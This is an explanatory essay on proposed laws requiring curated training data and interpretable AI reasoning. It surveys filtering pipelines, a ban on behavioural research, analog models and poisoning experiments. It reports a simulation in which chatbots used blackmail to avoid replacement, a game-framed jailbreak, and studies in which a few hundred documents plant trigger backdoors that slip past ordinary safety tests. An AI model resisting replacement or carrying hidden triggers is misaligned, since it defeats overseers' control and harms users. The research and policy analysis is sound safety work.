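# Laws to require curated training data and interpretable AI reasoning: the arguments, the evidence and the response of legislatures

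## What the two demands mean: training data, model reasoning and legal duties

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them by training a neural network on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting models can write, code and answer questions without anyone having programmed those abilities line by line. The training text includes a lot that few people would choose to teach a machine, and developers cannot explain in detail how a finished model arrives at an output. Some scholars, researchers and campaigners therefore want the law to require developers to control what their models learn from and to be able to show how the models reach their outputs. China, the European Union and California have adopted rules that touch on these demands, and the US Congress and the UK Parliament have debated them.

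Both demands are vaguer than they sound. Curating training data might mean publishing a list of the websites used, or removing a whole field of research from the data. Showing a model's reasoning might mean sending a bank customer a letter that explains a decision, or producing a mathematical proof about the model's billions of parameters.

### From web crawl to finished model

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, describes training as an optimisation problem. The computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the actual outcomes. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability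 the model assigned to the actual next token. This is one bit if the probability was a half, and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of where those tokens come from, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage along with the model. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, then simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages, such as headers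 and footers, and left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number.

The team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality grades. A small classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) assigned the grades, after training on explanatory and chat-style text as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. The team included the best pages several times. In one illustration, the bottom 40 per cent is removed and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. To set each topic's share, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their test scores to predict the best mixture. This greatly increased the share of science and software.

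A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. Ettinger and colleagues added a short middle stage of training on 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, and then post-training, the later stages that shape how the model behaves. In post-training, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a good score. Reflection, the company behind the model Beam, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its main reinforcement learning run generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks.

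A statute about "training data" has to say whether it covers the tasks and scoring that a developer chooses for post-training, and the attempts that the model writes in response. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), argues that post-training methods also work by changing the distribution of data the model is trained on. If that is right, a definition limited to text collected from the web leaves out a stage of training whose purpose is to shape the model's behaviour.

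### What "uncurated" means

All this sorting is curation in the ordinary sense of choosing, filtering or removing material before training, and most of it is meant to improve performance. Reflection says it accepts a change to the data mixture if trial models of increasing size then reach a given accuracy with less computation, as long as training stays stable and other test results do not get worse.

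Some developers also filter training data for privacy and safety. Ettinger and colleagues removed 4.9 per cent of their academic PDFs when screening for personal data, judging each type of document by whether its author meant it for the public. Reflection reports that it filtered harmful content and personal data before pretraining. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), about a model trained on English and Chinese web text, describes a classifier for "policy-prohibited data". *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), about a family of Portuguese models, describes using a larger model to label pages for toxicity and educational quality, then training small classifiers to reproduce its judgements across the corpus. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the document on testing and safeguards published with the models, mentions "deduplication and classification" but gives little detail.

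Nobody trains a competitive model on a raw web crawl, so campaigners who call training data "uncurated" should mean that it was not filtered for safety or legality. Even that claim is too strong for several recent models. A legal requirement to curate would add a standard set by someone other than the developer.

### Two things called reasoning

Many recent models write out some working before they answer. This text is more commonly called a chain of thought, though Ettinger and colleagues call it a thinking trace. It is usually in plain language that anyone can read.

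People also use "reasoning" to mean the computation that produces each token (a word or part of one), including the tokens in the chain of thought. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in 52 layers. In nearly all of those layers, each token passes through 8 of 256 blocks of parameters, so choosing a single token uses about 23.4 billion parameters, none of which is labeled.

The reasoning a model writes out may not match the computation that produces its answer. Reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem can reward a correct final answer regardless of the working, so it does not guarantee that the working reports what determined the answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately the working reports this.

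A model's computation can matter even when its answers are good. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that two networks can score equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, so that they behave differently once the situation changes. The California committee's paper gives a medical example with a simpler kind of model. A hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk, and one of the most accurate models recommended sending asthmatics home. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, but only because the hospital gave them extra care, so following the recommendation could have killed people.

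### Interpretability and the reasons due to a refused applicant

*Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how a model works internally, from explainability, which concerns why it made a particular decision. A person can answer both questions about a short decision tree by reading it from top to bottom. People cannot read a large neural network this way, and for such a network interpretability means a set of methods for examining its internal computations to find out why it produced an output.

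When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know which facts counted against her, whether they are correct and how to contest the refusal. A letter explaining that her debts are too high for her income may give her what she needs without mentioning neural networks. A map of the network's internals would be useless to her, though it might help a supervisor discover that the network had inferred her ethnicity from her address.

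The law has mostly dealt with the applicant's problem. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee distinguishes automated decision systems, which are narrow tools that produce a score or recommendation, from frontier models, the most capable general models of their time (laws usually define them by training compute or the developer's revenue). The principles of notice and explanation apply to automated decision systems. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included both principles, and AB 1018, a 2025 California bill, would require that people be told about such a system and allowed to opt out of it, correct their data and appeal. Demands for interpretability mainly concern frontier models. The two categories overlap when a bank uses a general model to process loan files.

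An explanation can also satisfy its reader and be wrong. Ramachandram and colleagues warn that explanations constructed afterwards for an opaque model may mislead people and give them unwarranted confidence in the system. They cite research in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched their prior knowledge, while laypeople gave more weight to whether the explanation accurately reflected the model. They add that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation.

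### One clause, eight duties

A hypothetical law might say, "The developer of a frontier model shall answer for the data and the reasoning of the model." If the developer's web crawl included a programming forum where some users post working malware, and a bank using the model had just refused a loan, the developer's duties would depend on what "answer for" means.

| Duty | What the clause then requires |
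| --- | --- |
| Data: disclose the sources | List web forums, or this forum by name. The malware stays in. |
| Data: document the filtering | Record which filters ran and what they removed. "We did not filter for malware" is a lawful entry. |
| Data: filter to a standard | Run a filter that catches, say, 95 per cent of the malware in a test sample. A stray post is no breach. |
| Data: ban a category | Train on no malware at all. One surviving post is a breach, and a security textbook that reprints malicious code may have to go as well. |
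| Reasoning: report the methods | Publish how the developer studied the model's reasoning. "We did not" may be enough. |
| Reasoning: keep the written reasoning readable | Avoid training that would turn the chain of thought into something a person cannot follow. |
| Reasoning: give reasons for decisions | Supply what the bank needs to tell the applicant which facts led to the refusal. |
| Reasoning: prove a claim about the internals | Show from the model's computations that, for example, the applicant's ethnicity played no part. |

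Disclosure and documentation rules change what outsiders know about a model, while a filtering standard or a ban changes the model itself. California's AB 2013 is a disclosure law, and the EU AI Act requires developers of general models to publish a summary of their training content. That summary can be very general. Anthropic (2026), in its summary for Claude Opus 5, says the material its crawlers may encounter includes "most forms of publicly available online data". An outside evaluation, AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gave the general-information part of that document about 48 for clarity and 71 for overall transparency, on a scale where other entries reach 100. A much stricter approach comes from the law professor Martin Skladany, who would keep research on human weaknesses, such as behavioural economics, out of training sets altogether. He calls this "datarails", according to Penn State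 Dickinson Law's *Professor Martin Skladany proposes 'Datarails' as a new AI safety measure*.

The reasoning duties don't build on one another as neatly, because they serve different people. A developer could give every refused applicant a fair account of the decision and know nothing about the network's internals. Readability is the easiest for developers to damage by accident. If training rewards a chain of thought for looking good, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. In a revision to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) reports that it has continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. This practice is voluntary, and a readability duty would make something like it a legal requirement.

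### The premises of the regulatory argument

A mandate is justified only if the training data or the model's opacity causes harm, the remedy works at an acceptable cost, developers won't adopt it voluntarily, and a regulator can check compliance. These conditions can be weaker for a disclosure duty than for a ban, because publishing a list of sources burdens developers less than losing those sources.

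Harm from data is easiest to show in decision systems. The committee's paper describes a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that picked out families for child-welfare investigation. Its training data covered only low-income families who used public services, and it disproportionately targeted low-income families. With language models, many more steps lie between a given set of pages and a given behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues firmly believe that data shapes behaviour, but they also hold that these steps are poorly understood. Legislators therefore face an "evidence dilemma", a term the committee quotes from the International AI Safety Report. Measures taken early may prove useless, but waiting for proof may leave too little time to act.

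Would better data produce a better model? Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a mathematical reason for doubt. Suppose that training could settle on either of two solutions: U, which is simple and misaligned (it pursues aims that nobody intended), and V, which is complex and does what the developer wants. V fits the data better. In Bayesian statistics, the logarithm of the odds in favour of U after *n* examples is roughly

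*n* × (loss of V − loss of U) + (complexity of V − complexity of U) × log *n*

The first term, which favours V, grows with *n*, while the second, which favours U, grows only with log *n*, so U can stay ahead until *n* is large. With invented gaps of 0.01 in loss and 10 in complexity, U is far ahead at 1,000 examples and V is only slightly ahead at 10,000. Flawless data would not prevent this. However, the result applies to idealised Bayesian learning, and the position paper acknowledges that real training may not follow it.

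Filtering training data can also remove useful material. Reflection applied a widely used set of quality rules, meant to catch junk, to the technical web pages in its final training mixture, and found that they would have deleted 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in mathematics, code and science. A crude filter required by law could do comparable damage and might still leave the dangerous skill in place. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that any skill the model has in cyberattack and defence "likely emerges from its general capabilities" and not from targeted training. That is a company's opinion about one model, and it is not based on an experiment in removing data.

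Developers already do some of this voluntarily, as the toxicity and harmful-content filters show. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes that model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoiding the relevant training. The premise still holds in a narrower form: some developers will not filter at all, and those that do will stop where filtering begins to reduce performance. Reflection's test for changes to its data could create such a limit, because a safety filter that made training less efficient would fail the test unless the company made an exception.

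Inspectors need access to check whether a developer has complied. An inspector who wanted to find the malware forum in Olmo 3's training data could search for it, because the Allen Institute published the data. Most developers do not publish theirs. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, but Ettinger and colleagues note that developers have not disclosed the pretraining data for the leading open-weight models used in reinforcement-learning research. To check a model's reasoning, an inspector also needs an agreed test, and Ramachandram and colleagues find that most regulatory documents specify neither a method nor a metric for judging an explanation.

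## Proposals put to lawmakers: banned data, cleaned datasets and models open to study

Any law that requires curation must define which data to exclude. Skladany makes an unusually specific proposal in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in November 2025. The essay proposes that lawmakers ban developers from training models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, so that the models cannot use that research against their users.

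### What datarails would remove

Behavioural economics studies the predictable ways people's choices depart from careful calculation. Skladany's list includes framing effects (an option looks better or worse depending on its description), loss aversion (losing $50 hurts more than gaining $50 pleases), anchoring (the first number people hear pulls their later estimates towards it), herd behaviour and present bias. He would also exclude neuroscience research on how regions of the brain interact and on how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. He expects the list to grow, and suggests research on child development as a relatively uncontroversial addition.

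Companies already build feeds and games around these weaknesses, and he expects chatbots to exploit them more subtly, for advertisers or foreign governments. He also fears that models will act for their own ends, and opens with an Anthropic simulation in which chatbots used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

One argument for regulating training data is that guardrails can fail. Developers now rely mostly on guardrails to stop a model from giving certain answers, but Skladany points out that nobody can foresee every way around them. One hacker told ChatGPT that he wanted to "play a game" and, by his own account, got bomb-making instructions through the fictional scenario that followed. Guardrails can also miss subtle harms, since a chatbot that slightly distorts the truth in thousands of conversations may never give an answer that a filter would flag. Developers can review a dataset before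 anyone uses the model, and Skladany thinks this is much easier than moderating social media, where companies must catch forbidden videos as hundreds of millions of people upload them.

He is right that a fixed dataset is easier to work on than a live platform. But the automatic filters that cut down Olmo 3's web crawl mostly screened for things a program can recognise with fairly little computation, such as spam and duplicates. A page about loss aversion is just as easy to delete but harder to find, because it may never use the term.

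Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion remaining documents discusses a banned finding, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everything else. The filter would remove 9.2 million banned documents and about 97 million others, and would leave 485,000 banned documents in the data.

### Whether a model could work it out anyway

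Skladany concedes that a model might discover the same weaknesses by studying how people communicate. He says this is a future possibility and does not excuse doing nothing now.

There is reason to expect that a model trained by present methods would learn which appeals work on whom even without the behavioural research. The web is full of the behaviour that the research describes, such as sales pages with countdown clocks, fundraising letters, people haggling on forums, and novels in which one character plays on another's guilt. Learning which appeals work helps a model predict the next word of such texts. It can do this without meeting the phrase "loss aversion", much as salespeople did long before behavioural economics existed. By contrast, few pages contain a working recipe for a nerve agent, and ordinary writing does not repeat it in other forms. A ban on training data should therefore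 work best for rare, specific facts and worst for general patterns in how people behave, which are what Skladany's proposal targets. How much a model would lose is an empirical question, and he offers no experiment on it.

Some of his examples have little to do with research papers. He writes that companies have trained chatbots to curry favour with users so that they return. A model learns to do this in post-training if flattering answers earn better scores, whether or not its training data included research on dopamine. The ban also would not cover text a model receives while in use. A user could paste a textbook chapter on anchoring into the conversation, or the model could find one through a web search.

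The ban might still help, because a model trained without the literature would lack the names of the techniques and the measurements of how well each one works. A propagandist who asked it for the most effective known framing of a false claim would have to supply more of the expertise himself.

That gain would come with a loss of useful knowledge. A shopper might ask a chatbot why a "was $200" label makes $120 look cheap, and the answer is anchoring. Doctors need to know how regions of the brain interact to understand epilepsy or the effects of a stroke. Skladany would allow exceptions for limited medical and public-health systems, and for specialised educational tools isolated from the internet and from other AI programs. These exceptions would help a hospital that can pay for a special system, but a nurse or a student using an ordinary chatbot would get a version without the science.

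It is also unclear what the ban would cover. "Research" suggests academic journals, but Skladany also wants to exclude "information on framing effects", which would include newspaper articles, marketing textbooks and government advice on avoiding scams. Read literally, the ban would also cover his own essay, which explains how video games hold players with bonuses at unpredictable intervals.

### The comparison with Chinese censorship

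Skladany argues that large-scale scrubbing is feasible, citing China's removal of discussion of Tiananmen Square from what he calls its Great Firewall. He adds that Pakistan has since adopted the technique.

The comparison with the Great Firewall is weak in two ways. First, the Firewall controls what people in China can reach online through constant blocking and deletion, and internet users keep inventing substitutes for forbidden terms, such as "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 crackdown. That looks more like the "whack-a-mole" Skladany wants to escape than like a single pass over a dataset. China does regulate training data, but under separate rules. Second, the crackdown was an event, and a reader who never sees an account of it cannot deduce that it happened, whereas loss aversion can be inferred from ordinary text, such as arguments over refunds.

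The example also raises the risk that a government could keep models from learning about some subjects for political reasons. Skladany does not address this risk. He wants policymakers to draw up the list of forbidden data and add to it as research advances, but he sets no limit on what they may add.

### How an inspector would check a ban

Skladany proposes four checks within a country. Developers would document how they excluded the banned material and disclose a random sample of their training data. Government staff would try to jailbreak models, or trick them past their guardrails, to see whether they contain the banned research. Outside hackers could earn bounties for doing the same.

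The random sample is the most promising of these. With the invented figures above, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten banned pages if the developer had not filtered at all, so the inspector would almost certainly notice. If the developer had run the 95 per cent filter, such samples would contain about half a banned page on average, and roughly 60 per cent of them would contain none. Sampling can therefore enforce a duty to filter, but it can't show that a dataset is free of a banned subject. The inspector would have to draw the sample, because a developer could choose clean documents.

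Jailbreaking a model gives much weaker evidence of whether it was trained on banned data. A model that can explain loss aversion may have learned it from a banned paper or a magazine, or inferred it from millions of ordinary pages. A long passage reproduced word for word from a banned article would be better proof. If jailbreaking reveals nothing, the model may still have been trained on banned data and be good at refusing to disclose it.

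Skladany hopes for an international treaty, and says that international restrictions have effectively held back nuclear proliferation and gene editing. He also expects foreign developers to comply with American rules to keep access to American customers. That is plausible for a company selling subscriptions in the United States, but less plausible for a foreign developer who publishes an open-weight model, since Americans can download the model without the developer doing business in the country.

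### Cleaning and documenting datasets

Earlier critics of training data worried more about racism and misogyny than about manipulation. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, urged researchers to put resources into curating and documenting datasets instead of taking in everything on the web. It did not include a draft law.

CJR's *Op-Ed* (2024), by Anika Collier Navaroli in the Columbia Journalism Review, raises the same concern and asks Congress for an agency with the power to make companies audit and clean their original training data. The agency would also prohibit synthetic data, meaning text or images generated by AI. Navaroli, who had held senior policy positions at Twitter and Twitch, argues that models reproduce the biases and errors in their training data, so training new models on their output entrenches those faults.

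One of her examples shows why documentation might have to come first. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator easily produced violent and misogynistic pictures. He said this gave him "insight into what the training dataset probably was", which suggests that even an employee had to guess what the dataset contained.

Cleaning datasets would not fix every problem that Navaroli attributes to bad data. One of the problems she lists is that chatbots have cited invented court cases. A model trained only on accurate law reports can still invent a case, because it has learned what a citation looks like and can produce a plausible one.

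The ban on synthetic data would restrict current training methods more than Navaroli perhaps intended. Olmo 3's middle stage of training relied heavily on such data, and reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a program can often check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct before the model learns from it. The feedback loop Navaroli describes is a greater danger where nobody checks the output. A rule requiring developers to test synthetic data before using it would meet her concern while disrupting current methods less than a ban.

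### Hartzog's case against half-measures

Navaroli's agency would still leave a company free to use its cleaner model against the public. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog had made this point to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hartzog, 2023), he listed four popular remedies that he called half-measures: transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles and giving individuals control over their data. He considers them necessary but fears that lawmakers will adopt them alone and believe the job is done.

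He argues that transparency about a system doesn't amount to understanding it, and that people without power often can't act on what they learn. A borrower who discovers that a bank used AI to refuse her a loan can't change the outcome unless the law also gives her a remedy. He goes further on bias, saying that accurate systems are "if anything, more dangerous" because powerful institutions find them more attractive. For example, a face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone is a better surveillance tool than one that often makes mistakes.

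Hartzog wants Congress to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on those who build and deploy AI. The law has long placed such duties on people whom others have to trust. He would also ban certain uses, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and fully automated hiring and firing. He suggests licensing too, which would require a company to justify a system before selling it. The closest he comes to proposing a rule on training data is calling for strict limits on the secondary use of personal data, with protection against scraping, the automated copying of web pages.

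A duty of loyalty is another way to address the harm that troubles Skladany. If a shopping chatbot invented a deadline to hurry a customer into a purchase, an inspector enforcing datarails would ask whether the model was trained on research about time pressure. A court applying a duty of loyalty would instead ask whether the company had used the chatbot against the customer's interests. It could find the answer in the company's instructions and sales records, without knowing what the model was trained on. The duty is less help against a foreign propagandist beyond the reach of American courts, or against a model that manipulates people when no company intended it to.

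### What Amodei asks of governments and of laboratories

Hartzog's objection to transparency also applies to the most prominent proposal on interpretability, which comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI come from developers' inability to see why their models do what they do. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, which would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, and flaws that make a model easy to jailbreak.

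Most of his requests are to laboratories and researchers. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and invites academics and neuroscientists into the field. He commits Anthropic to the goal that interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also warns competitors that Anthropic will try to make money from the work, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision.

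Amodei asks much less of governments. He wants them to require companies only to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He expects disclosure to improve those practices, because companies will learn from one another and the public will see which of them behave more responsibly. He also wants export controls on advanced chips, to keep China behind. He argues that a lead of one or two years would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

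Amodei opposed a law requiring companies to conduct the scans, at least at that stage, because the methods were so immature that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". This is a strong argument against a general mandate, since inspectors would have no test to apply. His position also suits Anthropic, which already had a large interpretability programme to disclose and didn't have to prove that it worked.

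One of Amodei's examples suggests a more limited mandate. The law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, and he notes that this keeps opaque models out of such work. He presents this as a drawback of opacity, but it also shows that the law can require an explanation without prescribing a scientific method, leaving anyone who wants the business to find a method that satisfies the rule. These explanations may still reveal nothing about whether a model is deceptive.

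Timing is the weakest point in his plan. He bet that the scan would become reliable within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI was possible as early as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, voluntary effort and disclosure could leave several years in which such AI existed without a reliable scan. His remedy was to use a lead over China to make up the time, which governments might or might not choose to do.

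By June 2026 Amodei had decided that disclosure was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for qualified third parties to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tests would be mandatory, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The essay asks for no rule on training data and does not require interpretability. Yet in 2025 Amodei had warned that testing a model's behaviour was an unreliable way to detect deception, and compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists. A test for loss of control has to deal with the same difficulty, and a third-party tester without access to the model's internals could examine only its behaviour.

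### Small models for outsiders to study

Few outsiders have such access, because companies keep the parameters of their best models secret. To get round this, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish an "analog", a much smaller model built in the same way, for anyone to download and examine.

The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the larger model's parameters, or between 2.5 billion and 25 billion for a model the size of Beam. The developer would train it on the same data with the same objectives, then finish it by distillation, training the small model to imitate the large one's outputs. The developer would have to publish the analog under a permissive licence one to three months after deploying the frontier model. It would also have to publish a general description of the training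 data and either the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Compliance would be voluntary for the first year. After that, regulators could fine a developer or suspend its future releases.

Upadhyay and colleagues would use the Export Control Reform Act to enforce their rule in the United States. The Act is an odd choice because export-control law exists to restrict the transfer of technology, and their rule would force developers to give some away. Navaroli's rule would be incompatible with theirs because a distilled model learns from synthetic data.

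They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, mostly for computing time, or about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. This looks too low, because they accept that, with the same data, cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the parameters should then need about 0.5 to 5 per cent of the computation, or $500,000 to $5 million on a $100 million training run. They reply that the analog can share data preparation and infrastructure with the larger model, but that does not reduce the hours of computing that make up most of their estimate. A company that can afford the frontier model could still afford the higher figure.

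The proposal depends much more on whether findings about a small model hold for a large one. The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction, such as towards refusing a request. In one experiment, researchers studied models with a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular trigger sets off. They found a vector that suppressed the fault in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then used a small network to translate it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. A second group moved vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, and got nearly the same effect as with vectors made for the larger model.

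These results are encouraging, but the smaller model in each case had at least an eighth of the larger one's parameters. Under the mandate, it could have a twentieth at most, and as little as a two-hundredth. The second group compared models across a wider range, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that they represented words in very similar ways. This similarity makes transfer more likely but doesn't demonstrate it. The position paper's four authors all work at the same company, Martian, and one of them, Narmeen Oozeer, led the first experiment, so independent replication would be useful before a legislature relied on the claim.

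Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in very large models. This is the most serious limitation for safety research, because researchers cannot study deception in a model too weak to plan it. Translating a vector also requires access to the larger model. Outsiders could find a promising correction in the analog, but only the developer could try it on the frontier system, and the proposed mandate does not require it to.

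The paper cites Meta's LLaMA as evidence that open models are useful, since researchers have used it in more than 60 peer-reviewed safety and interpretability studies. But LLaMA was Meta's main line of models, not a reduced copy of a secret one, so its popularity is little evidence that findings from a reduced copy would apply to the full model. Publishing a model's parameters also carries some risk. The paper suggests output filtering as one safeguard, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

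The analog mandate comes closest of these proposals to meeting both demands. Researchers could examine the internals of a model trained on the same data as the commercial one and look for signs of what it learned from that data. They would still have only a general description of the data.

They would also have to wait until after release, which is too late for problems that arise in training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wants the law to make AI researchers post information about their training runs to a public database that anyone could monitor in real time, as Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported in September 2026. He imagines academics, auditors, nonprofits and rival companies watching it and warning of problems. But rivals and foreign governments would also learn from the database how to build the models. To write a workable law, lawmakers would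 have to decide which details the public needs and which should go only to an inspector.

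## Experiments in which training data produced harmful behaviour

Skladany offers no experiment to show that research papers make a chatbot manipulative, but researchers have tested whether training data causes other harms. They train copies of a model on different data, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare how the copies behave. The amount of bad data needed ranges from a few hundred documents to several million, depending on the harm and on when in training the data is added.

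### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Some training data is illegal regardless of what a model learns from it. LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, which the German non-profit LAION compiled from the web archive Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION then took the dataset offline.

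The suspected entries made up less than one in a million, but possessing child abuse images is a crime, so there is a case for removing them whatever their effect on a model. They are also easier to find than most of what campaigners want removed, because child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which a program can check a dataset against. Their effect on a model's behaviour is less certain. Thiel thought they probably had some influence on what generators produce, but a generator can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned from legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children.

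### How few documents can plant a fault

In data poisoning, someone changes a language model's behaviour by adding documents written for that purpose to its training data. A few hundred can be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many documents are needed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

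"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment in which researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They trained 72 models in all, three for each set-up. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a harmless fault, which was to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough to produce the fault, but 250 produced it at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

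Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant instead, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow. But the finding may not hold for a model the size of Beam, which is far larger than 13 billion parameters, or for faults more complex than gibberish, such as sabotage. In another test, the team taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the fault.

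The team also poisoned fine-tuning data, the much smaller sets of examples that developers use after pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present but still refused them without it, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the fault.

A legal limit on the percentage of bad material would do little to prevent poisoning. If an attacker planted 5,000 poisoned documents, a filter that caught 95 per cent of them would still miss 250, and a random sample of a web-sized dataset would almost never contain a poisoned document. Rules about where a developer gets its data, and who could have altered it, would address the problem more directly.

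### Whether text about hostile AI makes models hostile

A model might also pick up bad behaviour from text that nobody wrote to do harm. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), suggested that warnings about AI could help cause the behaviour they describe. The web contains a great deal of fiction and commentary in which AI systems lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A model that has learned to predict such text may behave like those systems when a developer later prompts it to act as an AI assistant. Turner asked researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies on small models and, if the results held up, try the remedies at an industrial laboratory.

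Readers of the post raised an objection that also applies to datarails. One of them, Raemon, argued that a sufficiently capable system would work out deception for itself, and that developers will want AI systems that understand these failures and can help prevent them. Turner replied that he was concerned with a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge, since training can teach a model what deception is without teaching it to predict that AI will be deceptive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later proposed the public database of training runs, agreed with the post but worried that people would use it to silence discussion of AI risk. Turner added a note saying that he was asking developers to change how they train models, not asking anyone to stop discussing the risk.

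In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. The first version got ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the harmful action in the third version's documents and the acceptable one in the fourth's.

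The team then gave each model questions that described a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

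| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The evidence that hostile text does damage is weaker. Adding more than seven million documents about harmful AI raised the rate by six percentage points in the situations they covered and not at all elsewhere. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, but the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of hostile text. A model that picked its answers at random would score 50 per cent, so the 45 per cent for ordinary web text may reflect the lack of a strong preference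 more than hostility learned from the web.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the harmful choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The model whose pretraining included text about harmful AI now made the harmful choice less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, a law requiring developers to delete such text could make their safety training less effective.

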